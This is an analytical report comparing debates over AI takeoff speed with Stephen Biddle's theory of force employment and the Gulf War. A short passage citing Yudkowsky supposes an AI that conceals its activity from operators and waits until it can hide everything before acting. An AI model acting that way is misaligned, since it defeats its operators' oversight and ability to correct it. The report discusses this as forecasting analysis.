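# Force Employment, Technology and the Speed of AI Takeoff

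## AI takeoff and military revolutions: the terms of the comparison

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Forecasters disagree about how long it will take, how much warning people will get, and whether one company or state could end up far ahead of everyone else. Much of this disagreement involves a question older than AI, which is whether sudden improvements in a technology have sudden effects on the world.

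Military scholars have argued for decades over how abruptly new technology changes war. Some hold that certain technologies, once armies reorganise around them, change war abruptly and make older forces obsolete. Others, above all the political scientist Stephen Biddle, hold that a weapon's effect depends on how troops use it and how the enemy responds. People who expect AI to change the world gradually often reason similarly. They argue that organisations take years to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and change incentives, and that rivals adjust in the meantime, so even a sharp jump in what AI can do should affect the world gradually. This report calls this the damping argument. War is a good test of it because armies have had to absorb new technology while an opponent tried to counter it.

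The comparison is easy to get wrong, though, because writers on AI use "slow", "fast" and "gradual" for several different things.

### How long a takeoff lasts

The simplest sense of takeoff speed is clock time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, says he described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. Duration matters because in a takeoff lasting hours, governments would have no time to react and developers could not test each stronger system before building the next. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*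 (2020) explains that Bostrom expected both to be possible over decades.

"Human-level" is a vague starting point for measuring takeoff, because a system can beat people at some tasks and fail at others, and it is hard to say how far past that level a machine must go to count as superintelligent. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure takeoff by what happens in the physical world. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On a classic fast view, centuries' worth of technology arrives within months, or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, and the world becomes unrecognisable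 over a few years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster. Cotra suspects that the pace of this progress is the main disagreement among people who seem to agree because they all expect human-level AI soon.

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, uses different end points again. His takeoff starts when AI could readily perform 20 percent of tasks and ends when it could perform all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he puts that interval at about three years, weighting jobs by economic value, and expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. He is timing what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

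### Whether it breaks with the trend

A takeoff can be continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, and still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with Mount Everest, which you would not want to ski down even though every point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The steepness of the slope represents the speed of takeoff, and a cliff would represent a jump.

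In a continuous takeoff, each AI system follows a slightly weaker one that had slightly smaller effects. In Barnett's forecasting terms, powerful AI arrives roughly when one would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. Many people call this a "slow takeoff", a label that has misled readers badly enough to prompt a complaint titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. A continuous takeoff may well finish sooner than a discontinuous one. If middling AI systems already speed up research, strong ones arrive earlier than they would have if little had happened before the final breakthrough.

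To say whether a trend has broken, one needs a way to measure the break. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* supplies the one most used in this debate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived at once:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units and had been gaining 2 units a year, and five years later a new design reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of more than ten years moderate or substantial and one of more than a hundred years large, so this one falls just short of large.

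If the technology had instead been gaining 40 units a year, the same climb from 600 to 800 in five years would be exactly on trend, and the discontinuity would be zero. People living through those five years would see the same change in both cases, but the past would have prepared them better for the on-trend one. A continuous takeoff can therefore be as disruptive as a discontinuous one, and its continuity is only weak evidence about whether institutions could keep up.

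AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed years, so a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once shows no discontinuity. This holds however startling the event is to the people present.

The result also depends on which trend one picks. Progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the old trend would have been badly wrong. Over several thousand years, the same change can look like part of a long pattern of acceleration. Barnett concedes that this is a problem for the idea of a continuous takeoff. AI Impacts researchers use their judgement, generally treating a faster pace as the new normal only after two surprising points in a row. They reserve the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, as opposed to points that miss a line drawn through scattered data.

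### World output as a yardstick

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that avoids the terms "human-level" and "superintelligent". He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be by far the most abrupt economic change in history. Barnett adds the possibility of "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

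AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the factor of four to historical estimates of world output, which reach back into prehistory. It looked for any doubling more than four times as fast as every earlier one, and found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though AI Impacts is less sure of this case because the records are so sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the criterion, so it counts as a slow takeoff by this measure.

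A weakness of the test is that it can count a takeoff as slow even though it looks fast. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy split into an AI-driven part and everything else. The AI part grows steadily but starts so small that it isn't visible in the total until it is about to dominate. A reply to the paper calculates where the line between slow and fast falls if AI can fully substitute for human labour. Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from just above 1 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output pushes that past a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

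Suppose instead that AI output grows tenfold a year. By the same reasoning, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and AI growth over the previous four years has raised the total by only about an eighth. Under Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential throughout, so the result depends partly on how steep the curve is.

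Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on AI Impacts' count of doublings, raises the more basic objection that output can lag behind the events that matter. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Speeding up the whole world economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Winning a political struggle, or persuading a government that a defective safety scheme works, might take much less. An AI that costs thousands of dollars an hour to run could be too expensive to replace many workers but still well worth the price to a political faction. The point of no return could then pass while growth figures looked ordinary.

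Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but growth in world output did not speed up markedly until around 1850. One critic answered that the leading countries were already growing unusually fast: Britain's population rose by about 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, against 0.18 percent for the world. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries would be a better gauge than the world total, and that the case supported him less than he had thought. I think his general point still holds in a more modest form, which is that power can change hands before technology's effect on the economy shows up in output.

 

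### Capability, use and outcome

Distinguishing capability, use and outcome clears up much of this confusion. Capability is what a system can do, use is what people and organisations do with it, and outcome is what changes in the world as a result. AI Impacts illustrates the difference, without using these terms, in a list of ways to measure progress in the cotton gin, the machine that removes seeds from cotton. Cotton ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions is a capability. The number of gins in service and the cotton that users gin per day reflect use. The cost of ginned cotton and the number of injured workers are outcomes. One invention could change one of these measures abruptly and another gradually.

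In the earlier example, a new machine reaches 800 units in the laboratory where the old ones reached 600, a discontinuity of 95 years. Suppose that one user in fifty switches to it each year and nothing else changes. After five years, a tenth of users have the new machine, and the average across all users has risen from 600 to 620. At the old rate of 2 units a year, that is ten years of progress in five, a discontinuity of five years, which is too small for AI Impacts to report. If prices follow the average user's performance, they also move smoothly. The damping argument requires only this gradual rise. Slow adoption doesn't reduce the eventual gain, since the average still reaches 800 once everyone has switched.

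A jump in capability sometimes doesn't change the outcome, because something else is causing the delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff, gives the example of vaccines (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argues that researchers can already design one in a day and that bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time.

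Yudkowsky argues, contrary to the damping argument, that institutional resistance would make the change more abrupt. If institutions hold back the effects of each weaker system, output stays on its old trend until some system is strong enough to get around them, and then the change comes all at once. He also argues that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act. In both cases, capability rises smoothly but the outcome changes suddenly. These examples show that this can happen, but not that AI has such thresholds, and Christiano doubts that they are common in technologies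 that people are working hard to make useful.

Cotra describes a similar divergence in her fast scenario. AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while physical technology would barely advance at first and then improve very quickly. People outside the AI companies would experience a sudden jump, although people inside would have watched it build for years.

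Christiano's gradualism and the damping argument therefore make different claims, although both lead people to expect gradual change. Christiano's claim is about capability. He expects that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed much of the world. The damping argument is about what happens after a capability exists. Either claim could hold without the other, since AI could improve in small steps that each spread through the economy within weeks, or a sudden breakthrough could take hospitals and ministries twenty years to absorb.

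Heavy friction makes a takeoff less likely to pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires weaker AI systems to spread widely enough to double world output before much stronger ones arrive. If friction delays the weaker systems but not the stronger ones, it removes the intermediate stage that was supposed to give people warning.

### The two military ideas

Force employment is the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses the troops and weapons it has. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues that it is central to modern war, and that the same technological change can have opposite effects depending on how the forces facing it fight. He gives most weight to a set of methods he calls the modern system, which lets armies survive and move under modern firepower.

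According to the revolution in military affairs (RMA) thesis, certain technologies, combined with new doctrine and organisation, change warfare abruptly and make older forces obsolete. *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a 1992 memorandum from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, defined such a change as new technology combined with new operational concepts and organisational adaptation. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich took the same view in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994) and added that such a change often increases military effectiveness tenfold or more.

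Krepinevich also had to distinguish speed from continuity. By his count, the shift from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about half a century, and the one to nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles about fifteen years. He still considered these slow changes revolutions, and compared them to water, which cools steadily but turns to ice at a particular temperature. Technical and organisational changes accumulate over decades, until within a fairly short time armies recognise that their old ideas about fighting no longer hold. This is close to Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, except that Krepinevich's armies must reorganise before they can benefit from crossing the threshold.

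Neither Biddle nor Krepinevich discusses AI takeoff in these works, which are about battle. The comparison here is an inference that matches a weapon's performance to AI capability, force employment to the way organisations use AI, and the result of a battle to AI's effect on the world. Any of these three matches could fail. The comparison looks safest where people must learn to use a tool made by somebody else, as soldiers do with a new rifle. Rifles do not help design their successors, so the comparison is much less safe where AI does the research that produces the next AI.

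## Biddle's theory of force employment

Biddle wrote *Military Power* to explain why some armies win battles quickly and with few losses while others stall or collapse. Experts have a poor record of predicting such outcomes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, academics, government analysts and senior officers used computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgement to predict American casualties. Biddle reports that the closest forecast was more than double the true figure, and that the next best missed by a factor of six. Most forecasts were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were off by a factor of over 200.

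Earlier experts had been just as surprised. In 1914 European governments expected a short war of movement and got nearly four years of trenches. In 1940 Allied leaders expected similar trench warfare, and Germany's rapid victory over France astonished even most German planners. After the heavy losses of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, many observers concluded that guided missiles had made the tank obsolete. Then the American M1 tank came through the Gulf War with almost no casualties, and by the mid-1990s people were calling it invincible. Biddle thinks so much depended in each case on how the armies used their weapons that looking at the weapons alone was not enough.

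### Numbers, technology and methods

Biddle sorted existing explanations of victory into three groups, which the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises. Many scholars explain victory by numbers and expect the side with more troops, people, economic output or military spending to win. This group includes the soldiers' rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender.

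Others explain victory by technology. Some of these explanations concern whether an era's weapons favour attackers or defenders, whichever side owns them. In this view, which Biddle calls systemic, the machine gun gave defenders the advantage in the late nineteenth century and the tank returned it to attackers in the early twentieth. Others compare the two sides in a particular war and predict that the one with the better tanks, aircraft and missiles will win. Biddle calls this the dyadic view. Many combat models are based on it, using equations named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester that calculate each side's losses from the number and quality of the weapons firing at it.

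Biddle found little evidence for any of these explanations. Nobody had shown that the three-to-one rule or Lanchester's equations held in real battles. The measures of national power that political scientists use most often predicted who won no better than a coin flip, and measures of how advanced each side's weapons were did little better.

The remaining factor was force employment. Historians and military staffs had long written about tactics, skill and leadership, but they relied on subjective judgement, and Biddle thought their predictions had also been poor. Combat modellers usually held force employment constant or left it out because they believed nobody could measure its effects. Biddle set out to analyse it as systematically as others had analysed numbers and equipment.

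### What he measures, and in which wars

Biddle limits his theory to one military task, the control of territory, because an army that defends its own country well may be bad at peacekeeping or at invading a neighbour. He judges success at this task by casualties, ground gained and time. A capable attacker destroys a large defending force and takes a lot of ground, quickly and with few losses of its own. A capable defender preserves its forces, holds its territory, slows the attack and inflicts heavy losses.

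These aims often conflict. One government might bomb an opponent for months to avoid losing soldiers on the ground, while another might invade at once and accept heavier casualties to end the war sooner. Biddle therefore predicts the three outcomes separately instead of combining them into one score.

Biddle applies the theory to operations, which are series of connected battles that follow from one plan, such as the German drive through France to the Channel in 1940. Winning operations is not the same as winning wars, and he accepts that a weak but determined state can defeat a strong one that cares less about the outcome.

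The theory covers conventional land wars of medium and high intensity. Medium intensity includes regional wars such as those between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and high intensity means world wars between great powers. Biddle leaves out guerrilla war, war at sea, the bombing of civilian targets, and any war fought with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Biddle does include the 2001 war in Afghanistan, which many people remember as a guerrilla war or a victory for air power. The Taliban were trying to hold territory, and some of their fighters survived American bombing and had to be beaten on the ground. Near the village of Bai Beche, Taliban troops held their positions through more than two days of air strikes before the Northern Alliance, the Afghan force allied with the United States, overran them.

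### Surviving modern firepower

Biddle starts from the fact that weapons have become steadily more lethal since at least 1900. By 1914 it was suicidal to move large numbers of troops across open ground in view of the enemy, and later weapons have mainly extended the distance at which exposure can be fatal. Armies have to move to take ground and fight to keep it, so they cannot simply stay hidden. They need a way to do both while exposing themselves as little as possible.

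By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had developed the modern system of force employment, largely by trial and error. On a small scale, troops use cover, such as a ditch or a wall, to block enemy fire, and concealment to block the enemy's view. They also spread out, so that one shell hits fewer of them and each can use whatever cover is nearby.

Attackers must eventually cross a gap where they have no cover. Other troops fire at the defenders to keep their heads down, which is called suppression. It works even if it hits nobody, provided that the defenders stop shooting for long enough for the attackers to cross. Small units choose their own routes, since cover differs from one field to the next and no general can plan for all of it. Finally, infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft fight together, a practice known as combined arms, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses.

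The methods depend on one another. Troops who spread out are harder to command, so dispersion works only if junior leaders can act on their own. Those leaders can cross open ground only if the artillery suppresses the right position at the right moment. An army that adopts one of these methods without the others may gain little.

Across a whole operation, attackers and defenders use the modern system differently. Attackers choose where to strike, so they can thin out their forces elsewhere to gain a large advantage on a narrow front. They may then try to break through the defences and drive into the rear, where they can destroy headquarters and supplies. Biddle considers breakthroughs rare, but they can win much ground quickly with few casualties. A more cautious attacker can seize limited ground and consolidate it before going further, which is safer but gains less.

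Defenders do not know where the main attack will come, and they will probably be outnumbered there. They therefore arrange their positions in depth, one behind another, so that an attacker who takes the front line still faces more fighting. They also hold back a large reserve. Depth slows the attacker, which gives the reserve time to reach the threatened sector and counterattack.

### Why many armies fail to master it

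The modern system has been public knowledge for about a century, but many armies still can't use it well, partly because it is hard to train for. Thousands of junior leaders have to read terrain, judge when to move, and coordinate with artillery and aircraft, all under fire. Conscripts who serve only briefly may leave before they have learned how.

Other obstacles are political. A defence in depth can mean letting an invader into the country before stopping him, which is hard to accept for people near the border and for states with little land to give up. A reserve that can counterattack may look to a neighbour like preparation for an invasion. Dictators may fear junior officers who are used to making their own decisions, and commanders in an army divided by class or ethnicity may not trust their subordinates to make them. Military bureaucracies and their suppliers also have incentives to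 favour spending on equipment over training.

Biddle describes these barriers but doesn't offer a full theory of which states will overcome them. A planner who knows how well two armies fight can use his theory of force employment to estimate how they would fare against each other, but it is much less help in estimating how well either will fight in ten years.

### The formal model

Biddle had worked on a mathematical account of land combat for years before the book. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991) relates the outcome of conventional combat to the number of troops on a given length of front. Biddle and his colleagues wrote a program for personal computers to do the calculations. They did this work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, partly to inform policy on reducing conventional forces.

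Like earlier models, Biddle's model in *Military Power* includes each side's troop numbers and technology, but it adds choices about how to fight. The attacker chooses how wide a front to attack on and how fast to advance, and the defender chooses how deep to make the defences and how many troops to hold in reserve. The model uses these choices and the forces available to calculate casualties, ground gained and how long the fighting lasts.

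In Biddle's theory, the outcome of an attack depends largely on whether the attackers get through the defences before the defender's reserves arrive in strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers who make careful use of cover advance 3 kilometres a day, and that the reserves need five days to arrive in strength. If the defences are 12 kilometres deep, the attackers break through in four days, before the reserves are ready. If the defences are 24 kilometres deep, the attackers need eight days, and the reserves stop them.

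The attackers could try to win the race by doubling their speed to 6 kilometres a day. But they would then have less time to find cover, suppress the enemy and coordinate with other units, so more of them would be exposed and their casualties would rise. They may run out of troops before they reach the far side. The extra casualties from moving faster increase as the defender's weapons improve.

The defender faces a trade-off too. Troops held in reserve can't defend the front line, so a larger reserve means giving up the first few kilometres more easily. Each side's best choice depends on the other's, so Biddle also analyses the model as a game. He looks for a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

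Biddle also uses the model to show why numbers matter more in some battles than in others. A large army that attacks in the open may lose its troops before it can use them. If it knows how to keep them alive, it can use its extra troops to widen a breach or to keep attacking after a smaller force would have to stop.

### When technology has a large effect

Biddle's central prediction is that better weapons have a large effect against an army that has not mastered the modern system and a much smaller one between two armies that have. In a simple example, again with invented numbers, two armies have 100 soldiers each. The unskilled army exposes 80 to enemy fire and the skilled one exposes 10. If enemy weapons hit 30 percent of exposed soldiers, the unskilled army loses 24 and the skilled army loses 3. If better weapons raise the hit rate to 60 percent, the unskilled army loses 48 and the skilled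 army loses 6.

With the same improvement in weapons, the unskilled army loses 24 more soldiers and the skilled army loses 3 more, so the gap between their losses doubles from 21 to 42. This is why Biddle expects the difference in real power between skilled and unskilled armies to grow as weapons improve.

But the skilled army's losses have also doubled. To keep them at 3, it must cut the number of soldiers it exposes from 10 to 5 by spreading out further, hiding better or suppressing the enemy more effectively. Biddle thinks the modern system becomes more demanding as technology improves, although its principles stay the same. He finds surprisingly little change over time in the results of battles between two armies that use it fully. This stability depends on both armies working harder to counter better weapons.

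Biddle writes that the modern system "damps the effects of technological change" because the people under attack adapt successfully. His wording closely resembles the damping argument about AI, but in his theory slow adaptation increases the effects of new technology, because an army that hasn't learned to protect itself suffers the full force of the new weapons.

If this reasoning carries over to AI, an inference Biddle does not draw in the book, the consequences of slow adaptation depend on who is slow. A company that takes years to learn to use an AI system will delay the system's effects, but a hospital or bank that takes years to learn to defend itself against hostile uses of AI could make AI's effects larger and more sudden.

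### What the theory does not deny

Biddle allows that numbers and technology can sometimes overwhelm an advantage in skill. He thought the Coalition's advanced technology would probably have defeated Iraq in 1991 whatever the difference in skill, but in his account it took both skill and technology to win with so few lives lost. Readers often take him to mean that technology and numbers don't matter. One reviewer summarised him as holding that superior force employment wins battles and that superior manpower, technology, firepower and mobility do not. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle*, a post on an American political blog, points out that this is not quite right.

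This distinction is easy to miss if one asks only who won. Biddle considers three outcomes, so he can say that technology might decide the winner while skill strongly affects the number of dead. Richard Kugler, reviewing Biddle in Perspectives on Politics, read him as giving force employment as big a role as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology. That is more accurate than the blunter summary, but it still treats the three as separate contributions. In Biddle's theory the effect of technology depends on force employment, so one can't tell how much a weapon will help without knowing how both sides will fight.

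A weapon can therefore look excellent in tests that assume a clumsy enemy but be a poor purchase if the real enemy is competent. Biddle thinks analysts who count only equipment will overrate armies like Iraq's in 1991, which had modern weapons but handled them badly, and underrate armies like North Vietnam's between 1965 and 1972, which was poorly equipped but fought well.

### Three operations

Biddle tested the theory by studying three historical operations, analyzing statistics, and simulating the Gulf War battle of 73 Easting on a computer. He chose two of the three operations because the rival explanations made clear predictions about them.

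Operation Michael, the German offensive on the Somme, began on 21 March 1918. The Germans broke through, although they had very few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, and artillery and infantry weapons still dominated the battlefield. Theories that explain victory by numbers or technology would have predicted that the defenders would hold, as they had for most of the previous three years. Biddle attributes the breakthrough to the Germans' use of modern-system methods against a British defence that was too shallow. He also considers other possible causes, including fog on the battlefield and the Germans' numerical advantage at the point of attack. The Germans could not turn the breakthrough into a decisive victory, and the offensive ended on 9 April.

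Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, was the reverse. The British attacked with a huge tank force, strong air support and far more troops than the Germans had. According to the usual account, tanks and aircraft had by then given attackers the advantage. But the British sent their tanks forward on a narrow front, exposed and without enough support from other arms. They met a deep, well-hidden German defence with large reserves, and the attack failed in three days. Biddle disputes two common explanations, that German tanks were better and that the British commander, Bernard Montgomery, had never intended to break through.

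These two cases are good evidence against the idea that tanks and aircraft made breakthroughs possible. The Germans broke through without them in 1918, and the British failed to break through in 1944 despite having them. But Biddle picked both cases because they were unusual, so we can't infer from them how often skill outweighs equipment. One side's mistakes also contributed to the result in each case. The shallow British defence helped the Germans in Operation Michael, and it is hard to say how they would have done against a deep one.

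Biddle chose the 1991 Gulf War because the Coalition's losses were so low that many people took the war as proof that technology had transformed combat. He agrees that American technology mattered, but he points to facts that technology alone does not explain. Many Iraqi weapons survived the air campaign, and some Iraqi units stood and fought. American Marines with older equipment also did well, and American units won local engagements without overwhelming numbers. He concludes that losses were so low because the Coalition combined advanced weapons with skilled methods, while the Iraqis left themselves badly exposed.

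The Gulf War supports Biddle's theory less clearly than the other two cases, because the Coalition had the advantage in both technology and skill. He could not observe the same war with Iraqis who had dug in properly, so he turned to simulation.

### Statistical tests

Biddle's statistical chapter draws on three datasets. The Correlates of War project supplied national figures that political scientists use to measure power, such as population and military spending. A database called CDB90 provided information on individual battles, and another called MILTECH provided information on weapons. He tested whether numerical superiority, the technology of the period or one side's technological lead could explain casualties, ground gained and the length of the fighting.

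None of these collections recorded how armies fought, so Biddle had to test force employment indirectly. He used nationality as one sign, reasoning that some countries' armies have been consistently more skilled than others. Another was the spread of results over time. If improving weapons affect unskilled armies much more than skilled ones, battles should have become more varied over the twentieth century, with some very lopsided and others as hard-fought as ever. If better technology favoured attackers or defenders in general, the typical result should have shifted instead. Biddle used the Goldfeld-Quandt test, a standard check for unequal variance, to see whether the spread had changed. For the length of fighting, he used hazard analysis, which estimates how likely an event is to end at each point, given that it has lasted that long.

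Most of the predictions Biddle drew from his own theory were fully or largely correct, while most of those he drew from the older theories failed outright.

These results are stronger evidence against the older theories than for Biddle's own. If numbers or advanced weapons reliably produced victory, these data should have shown it. The support for Biddle's theory is weaker because it relies on indirect signs that have other possible explanations. He uses an army's country as a sign of its tactics, but countries also differ in morale, politics and the quality of their officers, and any of these might explain why an army did well. Results could also have become more varied because the armies that fought each other after 1945 were more unequal to begin with.

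### Can anyone measure skill before the battle?

The Journal of Strategic Studies devoted a roundtable to the book in 2005, and Biddle wrote a reply. In their contribution, *Evolution or Revolution?*, Horowitz and Rosen (2005) called the book a major advance in the study of military power, a concept that political scientists rely on but often make little effort to understand. Biddle's theory explains military power only if analysts can observe skill separately from success. If they call an army skilled because it won, then "skilled armies win" is true by definition.

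*Military Power* gives a partial answer. A historian can assess many features of the modern system without knowing who won, such as how deep a defence was, what share of the troops was in reserve, how wide a front the attackers chose and whether the defenders had camouflaged their positions. Biddle uses such evidence for Operation Michael and Operation Goodwood. Other features, such as how well junior leaders made decisions under fire, are much harder to judge without knowing how the battle went.

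The Korean War shows how easily the reasoning can become circular. A student of the blogger at Lawyers, Guns & Money asked how Biddle would explain China's defeat of American forces in 1950, when the Americans seemed to have both better technology and better force employment. The blogger suggested that numbers still matter and that General Douglas MacArthur's strategy had put his troops in a hopeless position. Both answers fit the theory, which allows for numbers and does not cover every strategic mistake. He also suggested that the US Army fought less well in 1950 than in 1945 or 1990. That may be true, but a defender of the theory would be tempted to say the same after any defeat, so the claim needs evidence from before the battle.

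Later researchers tried to address this problem by recording force employment directly. In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the modern system using data on how armies fought in decisive battles between 1917 and 2003. This is a better design than using nationality as a stand-in, though the people who code such data usually know who won and have to keep that from influencing their coding.

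Biddle's formal model has had fewer tests. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) is a rare attempt to apply it to a war fought after the book came out, the five-day Russia-Georgia war of 2008. The model's predictions did not match what happened, and the article suggests that morale and unit cohesion, which the model leaves out, may help explain the difference. One short war can't refute the theory, but this is a fairer test than most because Biddle could not have adjusted the model to fit it. The mismatch also suggests that good methods may not be enough if soldiers are unwilling to carry them out.

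### Is the modern system itself a product of technology?

Another objection is that technology is still a cause in Biddle's theory, though an indirect one. Armies developed the modern system because machine guns and artillery had made the old methods suicidal. One could therefore say that industrial firepower did revolutionise war, through the new tactics armies adopted in response.

Biddle accepts that technology matters, since his account begins with the growth of firepower, but he denies that weapons determined the results. Every army faced much the same problem from the new technology. Some solved it and others did not, and those differences have lasted for decades among armies that could buy similar equipment. Predicting a battle's outcome from the weapons alone would therefore still give wrong answers.

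The objection has more force when the question is how suddenly technology changes the world. European armies already had the lethal weapons in 1914 and had worked out an effective response by 1918. Millions of people died while they slowly adapted. A historian who compared the battles of 1918 with later ones between skilled armies might see much continuity, but only because the comparison starts after the worst of the disruption.

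Biddle also describes the kind of weapon that would end that continuity, one that could reliably find and destroy any target on any terrain, however well hidden. The modern system works because terrain can still hide and protect people, and such a weapon would make cover, concealment and dispersion useless. He saw no such weapon coming when he wrote the book.

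## How skill and technology interacted in the Gulf War

Eight years before *Military Power*, Biddle tried to explain in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) why so few Coalition soldiers died in the Gulf War. In less than six weeks, 795,000 Coalition troops defeated an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand, with about 240 Coalition deaths, or fewer than one per 3,000 troops. That rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 Six-Day War and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its invasions of Poland and France. All the published forecasts of Coalition losses had been far too high.

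Hardly anyone was surprised that the Coalition won, or that it lost far fewer soldiers than Iraq did. Some forecasters had even used Israel's victory in 1967 as their model, but the Coalition's losses were ten times lower still, and that gap needed explaining.

### Why technology alone is not enough

Most commentators credited technology. According to one popular account, six weeks of bombing had destroyed the Iraqi army, or its will to fight, before the ground attack began. But about 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, while the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, fought back. Biddle counts at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles in the remnants of five divisions that resisted the main Coalition advance.

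In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, those 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 Coalition vehicles. The Coalition lost about 40 in the whole war.

Other writers attributed the low losses to the American M1A1 tank, which had a powerful gun, advanced armour and thermal sights that detect heat through darkness and dust. But the two US Marine divisions, which fought mainly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, few of which had thermal sights, lost a smaller share of their tanks than the Army did. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s had almost always lost to a force simulating the T-72, the Soviet-designed tank of the Republican Guard.

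Clever manoeuvre doesn't explain the result either. The Coalition's "left hook" went round most of the border defences, but it ended in a frontal assault on Republican Guard units that were expecting an attack from that direction.

### Why Iraqi weakness alone is not enough

Critics of the technological account said the Iraqis were outnumbered, demoralised or incompetent. The Iraqis were outnumbered in the theatre as a whole, but often not where the fighting happened. At Medina Ridge, an American force attacked a Republican Guard brigade of about the same size in prepared positions and destroyed it without losing a soldier.

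Biddle accepts that Iraqi troops were unskilled but objects that many earlier armies seem to have been just as bad. The British fought poorly prepared Italians in North Africa in 1941 and Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982, and Israel had a large advantage in skill in 1967. All of these attackers had loss rates at least ten times the Coalition's. Skill alone could explain 1991 only if the gap between the two sides was far larger than in any of those wars, which nobody had shown. This argument is suggestive at best because, as he admits, nobody can measure such gaps precisely.

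### What went wrong at 73 Easting

On the afternoon of 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna Division. The battle took its name from 73 Easting, a line on the map. One American troop of 9 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, under Captain H.R. McMaster, destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew.

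The Iraqis kept fighting. American crews heard bullets hitting their vehicles, and after dark the Iraqis counterattacked in several waves. But they had prepared badly. Instead of digging their tanks into the ground, they had piled loose sand around them. The piles gave away their positions on the flat desert and gave no protection against American rounds. Crews saw their rounds pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it, then continue into the distance. The Iraqis had also put a few observation posts out in front, which the Americans destroyed before any raised the alarm.

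Biddle argues that such mistakes would have hurt any army in the twentieth century, but that American technology made them catastrophic. In the sandstorm, thermal sights let the Americans see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis could. This advantage is lost against a tank in a deep enough hole, which is invisible from a distance. Its commander can watch from the hatch and drive up a ramp to fire once the attackers are close, so both sides see each other at about the same range.

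American control of the air had a less direct effect. Bombing had destroyed relatively few of the vehicles in this part of the desert, but Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of them because aircraft targeted vehicles. When the first tanks exploded, some crews apparently thought it was another air raid and ran for the shelters. In one American troop's sector, 18 minutes passed between first contact and the first Iraqi return fire. A one-word radio warning from the observation posts could have gotten the crews back into their tanks in time.

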